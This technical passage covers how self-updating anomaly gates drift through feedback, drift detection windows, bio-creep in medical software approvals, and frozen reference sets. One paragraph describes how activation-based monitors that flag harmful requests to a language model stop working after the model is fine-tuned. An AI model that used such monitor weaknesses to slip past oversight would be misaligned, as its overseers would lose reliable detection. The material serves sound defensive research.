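The in-distribution bank shows the same problem with pooled fits. Its pooled slope was 1.006, which would mean complete takeover if one bank in one stream followed that line. Within streams, the slope was 0.04 with 5 per cent outliers, 0.56 with 10 per cent and 0.96 with 50 per cent. So feedback is weak when outliers are rare but could become severe when they make up half the stream, a case the small average loss of 0.026 does not cover.

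Balachandran also used the model to predict the outlier share at which a dictionary becomes mostly wrong. The prediction was within a factor of about three of the measured value in all 96 settings. This is a lenient test because the streams had only four outlier shares and the measured value was near the lowest of these, 1 per cent.

The model's single number for impurity leaves out where the wrong entries lie. Two banks could each have 5 per cent impurity, with the errors scattered in one and forming a chain at the edge of the accepted region in the other. A gate refit on the second bank would accept new inputs further along the chain, while a gate refit on the first might change very little. Balachandran lists this simplification as a limitation and adds that anyone applying the model to a new kind of data must measure $a$ and $b$ again.

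The experiments also kept each encoder fixed and cached its features. They don't cover systems that retrain the encoder on inputs the detector admits, where a wrong admission can change the features of every later input.

### Filters that choose training data

In open-set test-time adaptation, the classifier does retrain. It trains on unlabelled inputs during use, for example to cope with fog or blur, but some of those inputs belong to classes it has never seen. A filter, much like those Lee, Lee and Lee tested on corrupted photographs, selects which inputs the classifier can learn from.

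Li and Shelhamer (2026), in *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy*, measured how many unknown inputs such filters catch. Half of the images in each batch were corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and the other half were equally corrupted pictures of house numbers, which the classifier should have rejected. The last column of the table gives an estimated range for the share of accepted images that were unknown. The lower figure is the share if the filter accepted every known image, and the upper figure is the share if it accepted only the known images that the classifier labelled correctly.

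| Method | What the filter rejects | Unknown images rejected | Unknown images among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR | Uncertain predictions | 9% | 48–53% |
| OSTTA | Inputs whose confidence falls after an update | 53% | 32–48% |
| SoTTA | Low-confidence predictions | 68% | 24–34% |
| UniEnt | Inputs unlike the known classes | 77% | 19–25% |

SAR's filter left the mixture almost unchanged, but it was designed to stabilise training, not to detect unknown classes. Even the best filter let through nearly a quarter of the unknown images.

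Better thresholds would not solve the problem. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) tried every possible threshold on two common confidence scores and kept the one that correctly sorted the most inputs into known and unknown. The better score sorted 76 per cent correctly on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, 67 per cent on ImageNet and 61 per cent on a smaller version of ImageNet. The errors include both unknown inputs accepted and known inputs rejected.

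Zhao and colleagues also describe how training can make a filter worse. These methods usually train the classifier to be more confident on accepted inputs. The weights of its last layer stay fixed, so it becomes more confident mainly by producing longer feature vectors. The vectors of unknown inputs get longer too, which makes it harder for a filter that relies on confidence to separate known inputs from unknown ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Hu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) computes part of its filter's score with a frozen copy of the original model, so training on wrongly accepted inputs doesn't change that part.

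Li and Shelhamer saw signs of this feedback when they sent whole batches of unknown images through an adapting classifier. Its training loss on those images fell by 0.018 on average, meaning it became more confident about them. The drop was small compared with the standard deviation between measurements, which was 0.17.

Imperfect filtering doesn't always lead to collapse. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, UniEnt raised AUROC from 0.78 to 0.87 despite its wrong admissions, whereas Tent, a method with no filter, lowered it to 0.70. UniEnt also trains the classifier to be less confident about the inputs it rejects, which can outweigh the effect of the unknown images it accepts.

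Results on ImageNet were much worse, with AUROC close to chance for most methods, including the unadapted classifier. Tent's accuracy on known classes fell from 18 per cent to 10 per cent even when the stream contained no unknown images, and to 6 per cent when half the images were unknown. Most of that loss came from the classifier training on its own predictions, so filtering out every unknown image would not have prevented it.

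## Telling creep from legitimate change

An engineer can detect creep only by comparing the gate, or its inputs, with an earlier state, and the choice of that state affects whether a slow change shows up. A rolling reference window holds the data from just before the current data, while a fixed window holds data from one chosen period, ideally before anything changed. The survey *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) describes several types of reference window. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on drift in e-commerce data, uses both a rolling and a fixed window. It prefers the fixed one for its large retail benchmark, partly because it takes much less computing.

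### Rolling and fixed windows

Suppose the mean of the inputs rises by 0.002 standard deviations a day. Ten inputs arrive daily and each window covers 30 days, so it holds 300 inputs. The means of two adjacent windows then differ by 0.06 on average, with a standard error of $\sqrt{2/300}$, or 0.082. The difference is only 0.7 standard errors, and chance alone produces one at least that large nearly half the time. A fixed window from the start shows the same drift more and more clearly:

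| Days since the reference period | Expected difference, fixed window | In standard errors (z), fixed | z, rolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 90 | 0.18 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| 180 | 0.36 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| 365 | 0.73 | 8.9 | 0.7 |

If the alarm is set at three standard errors, the fixed comparison will typically trigger it after about four months. The rolling comparison has about a 12 per cent chance of triggering it within a year, compared with 3 per cent if there were no drift.

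An engineer can recover the fixed comparison by keeping a running total of the rolling differences. Each window's mean is added in one comparison and subtracted in the next, so a year's differences sum to the last mean minus the first. The slow change is lost only if the engineer tests each difference separately and then discards it.

Longer rolling windows also help. With 77 days in each window, the drift in the example reaches three standard errors. But the length needed depends on the speed of the drift, which the engineer rarely knows beforehand. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), an evaluation of drift detectors, notes that large windows can miss rapid changes and small ones can miss gradual changes.

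A fixed reference window from January may set off an alarm every July, although the July data are normal for the season. Once the alarm has sounded, it also stays on and gives little information about new changes. The rolling comparison still picks up a sudden jump of half a standard deviation, at about six standard errors, so it makes sense to run both.

### Checking the gate itself

To check how the gate's decisions have changed, an engineer can keep three things from the day of deployment: a sample of vetted ordinary inputs, a set of known outliers, and a frozen copy of the gate. Changes in the inputs don't directly show changes in the decisions. Suppose the example gate's centre has crept from 0 to 0.5 while the ordinary data have stayed the same, and the known outliers are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1.

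| Measure | At deployment | Centre at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted ordinary inputs rejected, per 10,000 | 27 | 64 |
| Known outliers accepted, per 1,000 | 23 | 67 |
| Ordinary arrivals on which the live gate and its frozen copy disagree, per 1,000 | 0 | 6 |

Both versions of the gate score the same stored samples, so any difference in the scores comes from the gate and not from sampling. This makes the comparison much more precise than comparing scores on two batches of fresh inputs.

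The outliers have to lie near the edge of the accepted region, on the side it moves towards. If their mean were −5, the live gate would accept 6 in 1,000 instead of 23, which would look like an improvement. At a mean of 10, both versions of the gate would reject them all. In high dimensions, a modest set of outliers can't cover every direction in which the region could move.

The frozen copy avoids this problem because it scores every input that arrives. With a borderline share of 10 per cent, the example gate's false-alarm rate barely rises, but its centre settles at 0.35. The borderline inputs therefore arrive at 3.35, where the frozen copy rejects all of them. The two gates differ on about 10 per cent of arrivals, which an engineer would notice within a day or two on most streams.

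None of the three measures shows whether the gate should have moved. If the mean of the ordinary data really has risen to 3 and the gate has moved with it, the live gate correctly rejects half of the vetted sample.

### Approving each version against the last

Medical regulators face a similar problem when manufacturers update diagnostic software. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved only "locked" algorithms, which could not change after approval. It then proposed letting manufacturers release updates under rules agreed in advance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examined what such rules would have to do.

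The concern came from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests only whether a new drug is worse than the existing one by more than a set margin. If the margin is 5 percentage points and each new drug is compared with the previous one, the fifth new drug can be up to 25 points worse than the original, even though every drug passed its trial. Statisticians call this "bio-creep". Software makes it more likely because manufacturers can propose new versions quickly and cheaply.

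Feng and colleagues judged software by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. They considered an update acceptable if neither measure fell by more than 5 points and at least one rose. Software can still decline steadily under this rule. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 points and lowers specificity by 2.5. Each update is acceptable compared with the version before it, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

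They simulated this sequence over 200 time points, with 50 repetitions. In a second simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 time points, then switched between worsening and improving every ten. The table gives the sensitivity of the last approved version under six policies.

| Policy | What it compares a new version with | Steadily worse proposals | Alternating proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
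| Blind | Nothing; approves everything | Uninformative | 0.711 |
| Reset | The last approved version | 0.715 | 0.801 |
| Baseline | The first version | 0.779 | 0.749 |
| BAC | All approved versions | 0.778 | 0.799 |
| BABR | Approved versions, with credit for proven improvements | 0.777 | 0.799 |
| Fixed | Nothing; keeps the first version | 0.788 | 0.697 |

Reset lost about 7 points in the first simulation, even though it approved only about nine updates in 200 time points. Baseline prevented most of that loss but did badly in the second simulation. Its fixed comparison became too easy to pass once the software had improved, because a later version could lose much of the gain and still be better than the first.

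#### How the error guarantees work

The bad approval count (BAC) policy tests each proposed version against all approved versions, starting with the oldest, and stops at the first failure. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with at least one version approved earlier. A bad version can be approved only if it wrongly passes the first test it should fail, and the probability of this is at most the error level set for that proposal. The policy keeps the sum of these levels within a moving window of 15 time points at or below 0.2, so the expected number of bad approvals in the window is also at most 0.2.

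If the policy divides this budget evenly, each proposal gets an error level of about 0.0125, a quarter of the 0.05 that Reset uses. Stricter tests take longer to pass. When Feng and colleagues simulated proposals that each improved both measures by 4 points, average sensitivity over the run was 0.753 under BAC, 0.771 under Reset and 0.790 under Blind. BABR reduces this delay slightly by allowing more errors after the software has proved better than an earlier benchmark. Approvals alone don't raise the allowance, because a manufacturer could get them by alternating between two nearly equal versions.

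The guarantee covers only a limited period, because over an unlimited one the policy would use up its budget and then approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling updates in between.

The guarantee also assumes a constant patient population. In one simulation, changing conditions made some inferior versions look better for a while. BAC approved some of them and ended at a sensitivity of 0.633, while the first version would have scored 0.773 without updates. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), studies approval policies for changing populations. The FDA's *Safe Algorithmic Change Protocols for Modifications to AI/ML-based Software* describes a joint project with the University of California San Francisco,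 begun in December 2020, on updates that counter such performance decay and on ways to test many modifications on one central benchmark dataset.

A gate that checks each refit against the data it has just accepted resembles Reset, but it has less information. The medical policies use later data that shows which patients were really ill, whereas the gate has only its own decisions about which inputs to accept.

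### When step-by-step refitting follows real change

A learner that trains on its own verdicts can still follow real change under some conditions. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, studied a classifier that starts with labelled data and then receives a series of unlabelled batches, each slightly different from the last. The current classifier labels the new batch, and the next classifier trains on those labels. *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) writes the step as

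$$h_t=\arg\min_{f}\sum_{x\in S_t}\ell\bigl(f(x),\,h_{t-1}(x)\bigr),$$

where $S_t$ is the new batch, $h_{t-1}$ is the previous classifier and $\ell$ is the penalty for disagreeing with its labels.

One of their tests trained a classifier to sort American high-school portraits by gender, using photographs from 1905 to 1935, and tested it on photographs from 1969 to 1973. Without adaptation it was right 75 per cent of the time. Training it on its own labels for the latest photographs raised this to 77 per cent, and working through the intervening decades in order instead raised it to 84. The step-by-step method also raised accuracy from 32 to 88 per cent on handwritten digits that gradually rotated by up to 60 degrees. Going straight to the most rotated digits gave 33 per cent, and pooling all the unlabelled images gave 38.

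Their main proof requires a gap, or margin, between the two classes at every stage. No input may move further than this margin in one step, and the class proportions must stay the same. Training must also favour simple classifiers whose boundaries lie well clear of the data, since otherwise the old classifier already fits its own labels and training need not change it. The classifier must assign definite labels, not probabilities. Without the preference for simple classifiers, accuracy on the rotating digits fell to 46 per cent, and with probabilities as labels it fell to 44 per cent.

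Even then, the guarantee is weak. If inputs move at most $\rho$ per step and the margin is $m$, each step can multiply the classifier's loss by

$$\frac{2}{1-\rho/m}.$$

This factor is about 2 for very small steps and 4 for steps of half the margin. Ten very small steps could multiply the initial loss by around 2,000. Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which the loss grows exponentially, so no general proof can rule out this growth. If the classes are perfectly separable and unlabelled data are unlimited, a classifier that starts with no errors continues to make none.

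Kumar and colleagues also tested another kind of gradual change with the digits. Each batch replaced another 5 per cent of the upright images with ones rotated by 55 to 60 degrees, rather than rotating every image a little. The step-by-step method then reached only 33.5 per cent accuracy, no better than going straight to the final batch. Although the batches as a whole changed gradually, each new image was already far from those the classifier had been trained on.

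Foreign inputs usually reach a gate in this second way, mixed into an otherwise unchanged stream. Inputs can also fall in the gap between ordinary and foreign data, which the proof requires to be nearly empty. Self-training therefore suits a sensor whose readings all shift together, but not a stream with a growing share of borderline inputs. An engineer would need to know which of the two is happening before relying on self-training.

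### The same stream from two causes

We can't always tell creep from legitimate change using the unlabelled stream alone. Balachandran's proof compares two situations that produce exactly the same inputs. Suppose a gate gives higher scores to more foreign inputs and may reject at most a fraction $A$ of ordinary inputs. At deployment, a fraction $A$ of ordinary inputs score above the cut-off.

In one situation, the ordinary data haven't changed, but a fraction $s$ of arrivals are now outliers, whose scores have the same distribution as those of ordinary inputs above the cut-off. In the other, there are no outliers, but the ordinary data have drifted so that their scores follow the same mixture as all arrivals in the first situation. The gate receives the same stream and has the same stored reference set in both situations.

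Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive, with $A$ at 10 per cent and $s$ at 5 per cent. If 500 of them are outliers, all 500 score above the cut-off, along with 950 of the 9,500 ordinary inputs, for a total of 1,450. If the data have drifted instead, all 1,450 are ordinary, and the gate is allowed to reject only 1,000 of the 10,000. To be safe in both cases, the gate must raise the cut-off until only 1,000 inputs, or 69 per cent of the 1,450, remain above it. It then catches 69 per cent of the outliers, because their scores have the same distribution as those of the other inputs in the 1,450.

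In general, a fraction $s+A(1-s)$ of arrivals score above the original cut-off. If the gate rejects a fraction $f$ of these, it stays within its limit under drift only if

$$f\,[\,s+A(1-s)\,]\le A,\qquad\text{so}\qquad f\le\frac{A}{s+A(1-s)}.$$

If there are outliers, $f$ is also the share of them that the gate catches. Someone who knew that the ordinary data hadn't changed could keep the original cut-off and catch all the outliers.

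| Outlier share, $s$ | Most the gate can catch, $A$ = 10% | Most the gate can catch, $A$ = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 21% |
| 5% | 69% | 5% |
| 10% | 53% | 3% |

The last column uses the example gate's false-alarm rate. A strict limit on false alarms makes the ceiling much lower, because even a small share of tail-like outliers far outnumbers the few ordinary inputs the gate is allowed to reject.

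More data doesn't help, because the two streams have the same distribution however long they run. The vetted sample, the known outliers and the frozen copy would also give the same readings in both cases. A small change isn't evidence of legitimate drift either. If the original scores are normally distributed, drift could produce the 5 per cent mixture without moving any score by more than about 0.22 standard deviations.

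The ceiling applies to the worst case, in which outliers look exactly like unusual ordinary inputs. A gate can do better if the outliers cluster at a single value or lie far outside the ordinary range. But an engineer who relies on such a pattern is assuming something about the outliers that they can't confirm from the stream alone.

### Correcting a stale threshold without labels

Keeping the original threshold can cause more false alarms when ordinary data change. In Balachandran's tests, detectors calibrated once on their training data had a false-alarm rate of 19.4 per cent instead of the intended 10, while detectors calibrated on ordinary examples from the test data had a rate of 10.0 per cent. The training and test data differed mainly in the spread of their features, so correcting the mean alone closed none of the gap. Correcting both mean and spread closed about three quarters of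 it when the exact correction was known, but only 38 per cent when the detector had to estimate the correction from the stream.

Balachandran's alternative, certified decontaminated calibration (CDC), changes only the threshold. It first estimates an upper limit on the outlier share. To do this, it gives each recent input a p-value based on its rank among the old calibration scores. If all inputs were ordinary and nothing had changed, half of the p-values would be above 0.5. Outliers mostly have small p-values, so a shortage above 0.5 indicates how many there are. If only 45 per cent are above 0.5, the estimate is

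$$\hat s=1-\frac{0.45}{0.5}=10\%.$$

CDC adds a margin for sampling error to this estimate, then sets the threshold so that the gate rejects a fraction $A(1-\hat s)$ of all recent inputs, less another margin. Ordinary inputs make up $1-s$ of the stream. Even if every rejected input were ordinary, the false-alarm rate would be at most

$$\frac{A(1-\hat s)}{1-s},$$

which doesn't exceed $A$ as long as the estimate is at least as high as the true share. CDC doesn't need to work out which inputs are outliers. It also uses every arrival, including those the gate rejected, so it avoids the repeated trimming that shrinks a gate refit on accepted inputs.

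Drift usually makes the estimate safer. As ordinary inputs come to look more foreign, their p-values fall, and CDC counts some of them as outliers. But the estimate can be too low if drift is slight and many outliers look more ordinary than the typical calibration example. Ruling this out requires labels. Without them, an engineer can instead set a maximum outlier share by policy. The guarantee then holds for any kind of outlier up to that share, but fewer outliers are caught.

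Balachandran tested CDC on 1,695 streams where outdated calibration had pushed the false-alarm rate to at least 12 per cent and outliers made up at most 10 per cent. CDC brought the rate below 10 per cent in every stream, with an average of 4.2 per cent. The median share of outliers it caught was 67 per cent of the share caught by a detector calibrated on ordinary test examples, and 63 per cent in a repeat with new random seeds.

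Part of this loss comes from the safety margins, as the low average false-alarm rate suggests. With unlimited data, CDC would catch 66 per cent of the outliers in the worked example with 10,000 arrivals, close to the ceiling of 69. The measured figures are not directly comparable with the ceiling, because the outliers in the experiments were not designed to look like the ordinary tail. At an outlier share of 5 per cent, the median detection rate was 75 per cent, above the worst-case ceiling.

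The proof assumes that recent inputs are independent draws from one mixture, which a burst of outliers violates. CDC still met its target in all 840 bursty streams. Balachandran also derives a margin that would cover any arrangement of bursts up to a given length. With 4,000 inputs and bursts of up to 100, that margin is about 0.4, so large that the gate would reject nothing.

CDC handles false alarms well, but it doesn't identify the cause of a change. If the tail of the scores grows because outliers are arriving, CDC raises the threshold just as it would for drift, and the gate accepts more outliers.

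### Evidence from outside the stream

A few labels can distinguish contamination from drift if they come from inputs above the original cut-off. In the example with 10,000 arrivals, 1,450 inputs are above that cut-off. If there is contamination, 500 of them are outliers, and if there is only drift, none are. If ten of the 1,450 are chosen at random and labelled correctly, the chance that all ten turn out to be ordinary despite contamination is only about 1.5 per cent. Reaching the same certainty with inputs drawn at random from the whole stream would take about 83 labels. If outliers make up 1 per cent of the stream, it would take 44 labels from above the cut-off or about 420 from the whole stream.

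The sample has to include rejected inputs, which many gates don't store. It also has to be random. If reviewers see only complaints from users whose inputs the gate rejected, for example, they will mostly find mistaken rejections and may conclude that the gate should be widened. Reviewers also need information that the score leaves out, because the score alone doesn't distinguish the two causes.

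A second sensor can provide such information automatically. If one temperature gauge's readings keep rising while those of another gauge in the same room do not, the first gauge is probably failing. If both rise, the room is probably getting warmer. Weather balloons serve as the second sensor in satellite bias correction. The check fails if both sensors share the fault, as they might if they depend on the same power supply.

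#### Measuring safety before expanding

A measured outcome is often the strongest evidence. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) presents SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for the best setting of a system without trying unsafe ones. It was designed for problems such as choosing electrical stimulation for patients with spinal injuries, where a bad setting could cause pain.

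SafeOpt starts with at least one setting known to be safe, meaning that its result is above a minimum $h$. It also needs a limit $L$ on how fast results can change between neighbouring settings. If a setting $x$ has a measured result $f(x)$, another setting $x'$ at a distance $d$ is certainly safe when

$$f(x)-L\,d\ge h.$$

For example, let the minimum be 1 and $L$ be 1. From a result of 3 at setting 0, the algorithm can certify every setting within a distance of 2. If it then measures 2.5 at setting 2, it can go another 1.5 in that direction, but only 0.2 if it measures 1.2. SafeOpt's steps get shorter as the results approach the minimum, whereas the steps of a nearest-neighbour chain can all be the same length.

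Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt replaces $f(x)$ with a lower confidence bound computed from all results so far. It tries the certified setting whose value is most uncertain, choosing only among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, it never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds one close to the best it can safely reach. The proof assumes that the starting settings are safe, the noise is bounded, and the limits on the function's variation are correct.

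They tested SafeOpt on film ratings, where a rating below the average counted as unsafe, and on muscle responses recorded from rats with spinal injuries. In both cases it very rarely chose an unsafe option, while a standard search algorithm without the safety rule soon did. For one viewer who had given *Return of the Jedi* the top rating, the standard algorithm's fourth recommendation was below the threshold.

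The guarantee is harder to obtain in practice. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) found that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants that they knew of had replaced the proper confidence bounds with rules of thumb, so the safety proof no longer applies. The original bounds can be so cautious that the algorithm never explores, and they depend on a property of the unknown function that engineers can rarely estimate. The paper's own version, LoSBO, does not need that property and relies on the limit $L$ for safety.

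Unlike SafeOpt, a gate can't choose its inputs, but it can use the same rule for expansion. A login system, for instance, could add an accepted sample to the reference set only after the account's owner has confirmed the login.

Outcomes can also go out of date. The original SafeOpt never removes a setting from its safe region, which is reasonable only if safety doesn't change. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (2024) lowers each old confidence bound over time unless new measurements support it. Suppose a setting's bound starts at 3 and falls by 0.1 per step, and the minimum is 1. After 20 steps without new evidence, the bound reaches the minimum, and any further drop would end the setting's certification.

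## Frozen reference sets

A frozen reference set is a collection of vetted examples that engineers gather before deployment and never update with data from the stream. It gives a self-updating gate evidence that doesn't depend on its own past decisions. Engineers can use the set as an outer limit on what the live gate accepts, as a permanent part of every refit, or as the only evidence for deciding which inputs to store. None of these uses works if the way the gate scores the examples changes.

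### What has to stay fixed

If a gate's score comes from a neural network that keeps training, the scores of the stored examples change over time, so freezing the examples alone does not keep the reference fixed.

In *TOOD*, ElAraby, Nashed and Paull (2026) measured how far scores can move during training. They trained an image classifier on the ten CIFAR-10 classes in five stages, replaying stored images from earlier stages to prevent forgetting. The average score of ordinary first-stage images fell from about 18 to about 6, while outliers scored between 6 and 8. A threshold of 12 would have looked sensible at the start but would have rejected most first-stage images by the end. The classifier still labelled those images accurately, so its accuracy did not reveal the change. The AUROC for separating them from outliers fell by as much as 35 points. No gate was choosing the training data,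 so ordinary training caused the whole change.

Rescoring the stored examples with the current model and recalibrating each stage separately recovered most of that loss. These steps didn't help detectors that rely on distances between feature vectors. As new classes filled the feature space, the median distance from an outlier to its nearest ordinary neighbour shrank by about 28 per cent, although the vectors of the old classes had hardly moved. A frozen radius can therefore become too large even when the vectors of the frozen examples don't move.

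In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) instead froze the detectors and let the model change. The detectors were simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activations to flag content such as harmful requests or personal data. After fine-tuning, 43 to 54 per cent of them lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 1 to 3 per cent after quantization, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. New classifiers trained on the updated activations recovered most of the loss, so the activations still held the information, but in shifted coordinates. In a smaller test, realigning the activations without labels repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

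Another option is to encode each input and a fixed set of anchor examples with the current model, then describe the input by its similarity to the anchors. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that this substantially reduced the losses after fine-tuning, although a version with local anchors made them worse on one model.

The network can also be trained to keep its representation of old examples stable. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, passed the same images through a network after each of a series of training tasks. With replay, accuracy on the first task held up while the representation of its images steadily changed. Penalizing that change reduced it, but the network then learned new tasks less well.

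The simplest solution is to give the gate its own frozen copy of the encoder and let the main model train freely. This requires running a second network, and the gate doesn't benefit from later improvements to the main model. Engineers should also keep the raw examples, since they can't recompute feature vectors for a new encoder without them. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) describes this problem in systems that discard old inputs and keep only class averages. *Drift-Conditioned Structural Replay for Continual Cardiac Ultrasound Segmentation* (2026) stores each example with a record of the original model's response to it, so engineers can measure how the response to each example later changes.

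### An outer boundary

Suppose the example gate runs beside a frozen version of itself with a radius of 4 instead of 3, and an input must pass both. Nothing beyond 4 can then enter the memory. The live centre is an average of admitted inputs, so it can't pass 4 either. With an outer radius $R$ and a live radius $r$, the limit is

$$D \le \frac{R}{r},$$

or 1.33 radii here, however long the stream runs. The limit on accepted inputs also holds for other kinds of live gate. A chain of nearest neighbours stops at 4, and so does a radius that widens with each refit.

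An input has to pass both tests before the gate accepts it. In Giot and colleagues' typing experiments, the scheme that accepted samples matching either reference let in the most impostors.

An outer boundary also prevents a runaway. Once the live edge passes 4, borderline inputs can arrive no further out than 4, and they push less as the centre approaches them. With a borderline share $v$ and the average pull $P(c)$ of ordinary inputs, a centre beyond 1 comes to rest where

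$$v\,(4-c)=(1-v)\,P(c).$$

At a share of 35 per cent, the example gate's centre settles at about 1.57 with the boundary, whereas it had no equilibrium without it. During the quiet night that moved the centre to 5.2 without the boundary, it reaches about 2.4 with the boundary, and daytime traffic brings it back within an hour or so.

The boundary does not affect smaller movements. At a borderline share of 10 per cent, the centre settles at 0.35 with or without it, because the live edge never gets near 4. The boundary also limits only what the gate accepts, so it does not stop the gate from rejecting ordinary inputs. If an unbroken run of borderline inputs carried the centre almost to 4, the gate would accept only inputs between about 1 and 4, a range that contains 16 per cent of ordinary inputs.

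### A permanent share of frozen points

An engineer can instead mix frozen examples into every refit. Let them carry a fixed share $f$ of the weight, and let their mean be 0, the starting centre. If the adaptive points have mean $m$, the new centre is

$$c=(1-f)\,m.$$

In the worst case, every adaptive point arrived at the edge of the accepted region, so once the centre has stopped moving, $m=c+r$. Substituting this gives

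$$c=(1-f)(c+r),\qquad\text{so}\qquad D=\frac{c}{r}=\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

The displacement can't exceed this even if no ordinary input ever arrives again. In a mixed stream, a fraction $v$ of the adaptive points lie at the edge and the rest average zero, so $m=v(c+r)$. Writing $w=(1-f)v$ for the borderline inputs' share of the total weight, the ceiling becomes

$$D=\frac{w}{1-w},$$

which is the earlier ceiling $v/(1-v)$ with a smaller share.

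Both formulas assume a fixed radius and a centre computed as an average. The mixed-stream formula also assumes that the gate admits all ordinary inputs. For a total memory of 1,000 points, they give these results:

| Frozen share | Worst-case ceiling | Borderline inputs in a row before an input at 3.5 passes | Centre at a 35% borderline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 167 | never settles |
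| 50% | 1 radius | 183 | 0.64 |
| 80% | 0.25 | 275 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.11 | never passes | 0.11 |

Frozen points barely slow the drift at first. With 500 frozen and 500 adaptive points, a borderline input moves the adaptive mean by 1/500 of a radius and the centre by half that, 1/1,000, the same as before. The frozen points slow the drift more later, because their pull grows as the centre moves away from them. To keep out an input at 3.5 permanently, the frozen share has to exceed six sevenths, or about 86 per cent.

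A small share of frozen examples can fail to stop the runaway drift. With $f=0.2$, the centre can drift up to 4 radii in the worst case, which puts it at 12. A gate that got there would reject every ordinary input, so all its new points would be borderline and it would stay there. But it would also reject all its frozen examples, which is easy to check for.

The share must also refer to weight. If the gate keeps its 1,000 original points but adds every admitted input, the original share falls to 10 per cent after 9,000 admissions and continues to fall. This is the full-memory gate, whose displacement grows logarithmically without limit.

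Frozen points also stop the repeated trimming of a quantile threshold. Suppose the gate resets its threshold to the 99th percentile of the mixed data, and let $C$ be the fraction of ordinary inputs it accepts. When the threshold has settled, a fraction $C$ of the frozen points pass it and so do all the adaptive ones. Therefore

$$fC+(1-f)=0.99,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 1-C=\frac{0.01}{f}.$$

The false-alarm rate settles at 2 per cent when frozen points carry half the weight and at 10 per cent when they carry a tenth. Without frozen points, the gate rejects 63 per cent of ordinary inputs after 100 refits, and that share is still rising.

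Giving frozen points a permanent share of the reference set helps anchor a moving centre because the centre is an average. A nearest-neighbour gate doesn't average over the whole set, so the permanent share does little for it. Accepted points can form a chain that grows at the edge of the region, and frozen points in the middle have no influence on that chain, whatever their share. A nearest-neighbour gate therefore needs an outer boundary or a frozen test for admission.

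### Original data in models trained on their own output

Research on generative models has partly tested this idea. If each new model trains only on the previous model's output, quality degrades over the generations, which researchers call model collapse. In *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023), Bertrand, Bose and colleagues kept all the original images in every round and added $\lambda$ generated images per original. They proved that retraining is stable if the first model is good enough and $\lambda$ is below a limit of at most one half, so at least two thirds of the data are original. In experiments with diffusion models, retraining on CIFAR-10 was stable even with equal numbers of original and generated images, but retraining on photographs of faces was stable only when $\lambda$ was below about 0.5. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data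 Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) extended the proof to larger generated shares.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) added generated data to the original data, so the originals became a shrinking share of the training set. They proved that for linear models the error then stays below a fixed limit, whereas it grows steadily if new data replace old. Small language models trained on children's stories also did not get noticeably worse. An image model trained on faces got worse slowly even with the originals present and stopped producing details such as glasses.

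A shrinking share of real data can be enough here because a model's random errors have no preferred direction, unlike a run of borderline inputs. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) analyzes a normal distribution refitted to accumulated data. If all later data are generated, the variance of the estimated mean never exceeds twice its value for the original sample. For 1,000 standard normal points, the typical error rises from 0.032 to at most 0.045. The error shrinks to zero only if new real data keep arriving, but any fixed share in each batch is enough, even if nobody can tell which points are real.

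*When Models Don't Collapse* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2025) limits how far these results extend. It proves that collapse is avoidable under standard smoothness conditions, even as the original data's share of the training set approaches zero. It also constructs families of distributions where the first model is excellent but the second is likely to fail, even though the original data are still in the training set.

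Retaining the original data limits the damage from random error, but it does not protect a gate against biased selection unless the originals keep a fixed weight. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse*, Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) kept all earlier data but added only the generated samples closest to a preferred target. The spread of the data then shrinks towards zero as a power of the number of rounds, and the mean moves to the target. A full-memory gate with a refitted quantile threshold loses coverage in a similar way, because it too keeps its original points while adding only a trimmed sample. The real inputs that a gate accepts also do not count as the new real data in Turgeman and Tirer's result, because the gate has already removed the unusual ones.

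### Admission on frozen evidence alone

In the outer-boundary and permanent-share designs, the live gate still helps decide which inputs to store. Balachandran's WARDEN removes the gate from that decision. WARDEN keeps a dictionary of outliers and uses a frozen scorer to test each candidate only against a frozen reserve of ordinary examples, so the dictionary's current contents don't affect the test.

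Balachandran used a reserve of $m=1{,}500$ examples and processed inputs in batches of 64. For each input, WARDEN first computes a conformal p-value from its rank among the reserve scores:

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of reserve examples that look at least as foreign}}{m+1}.$$

An input more foreign than the whole reserve gets the smallest possible value, 1/1,501. An ordinary input is equally likely to take any rank.

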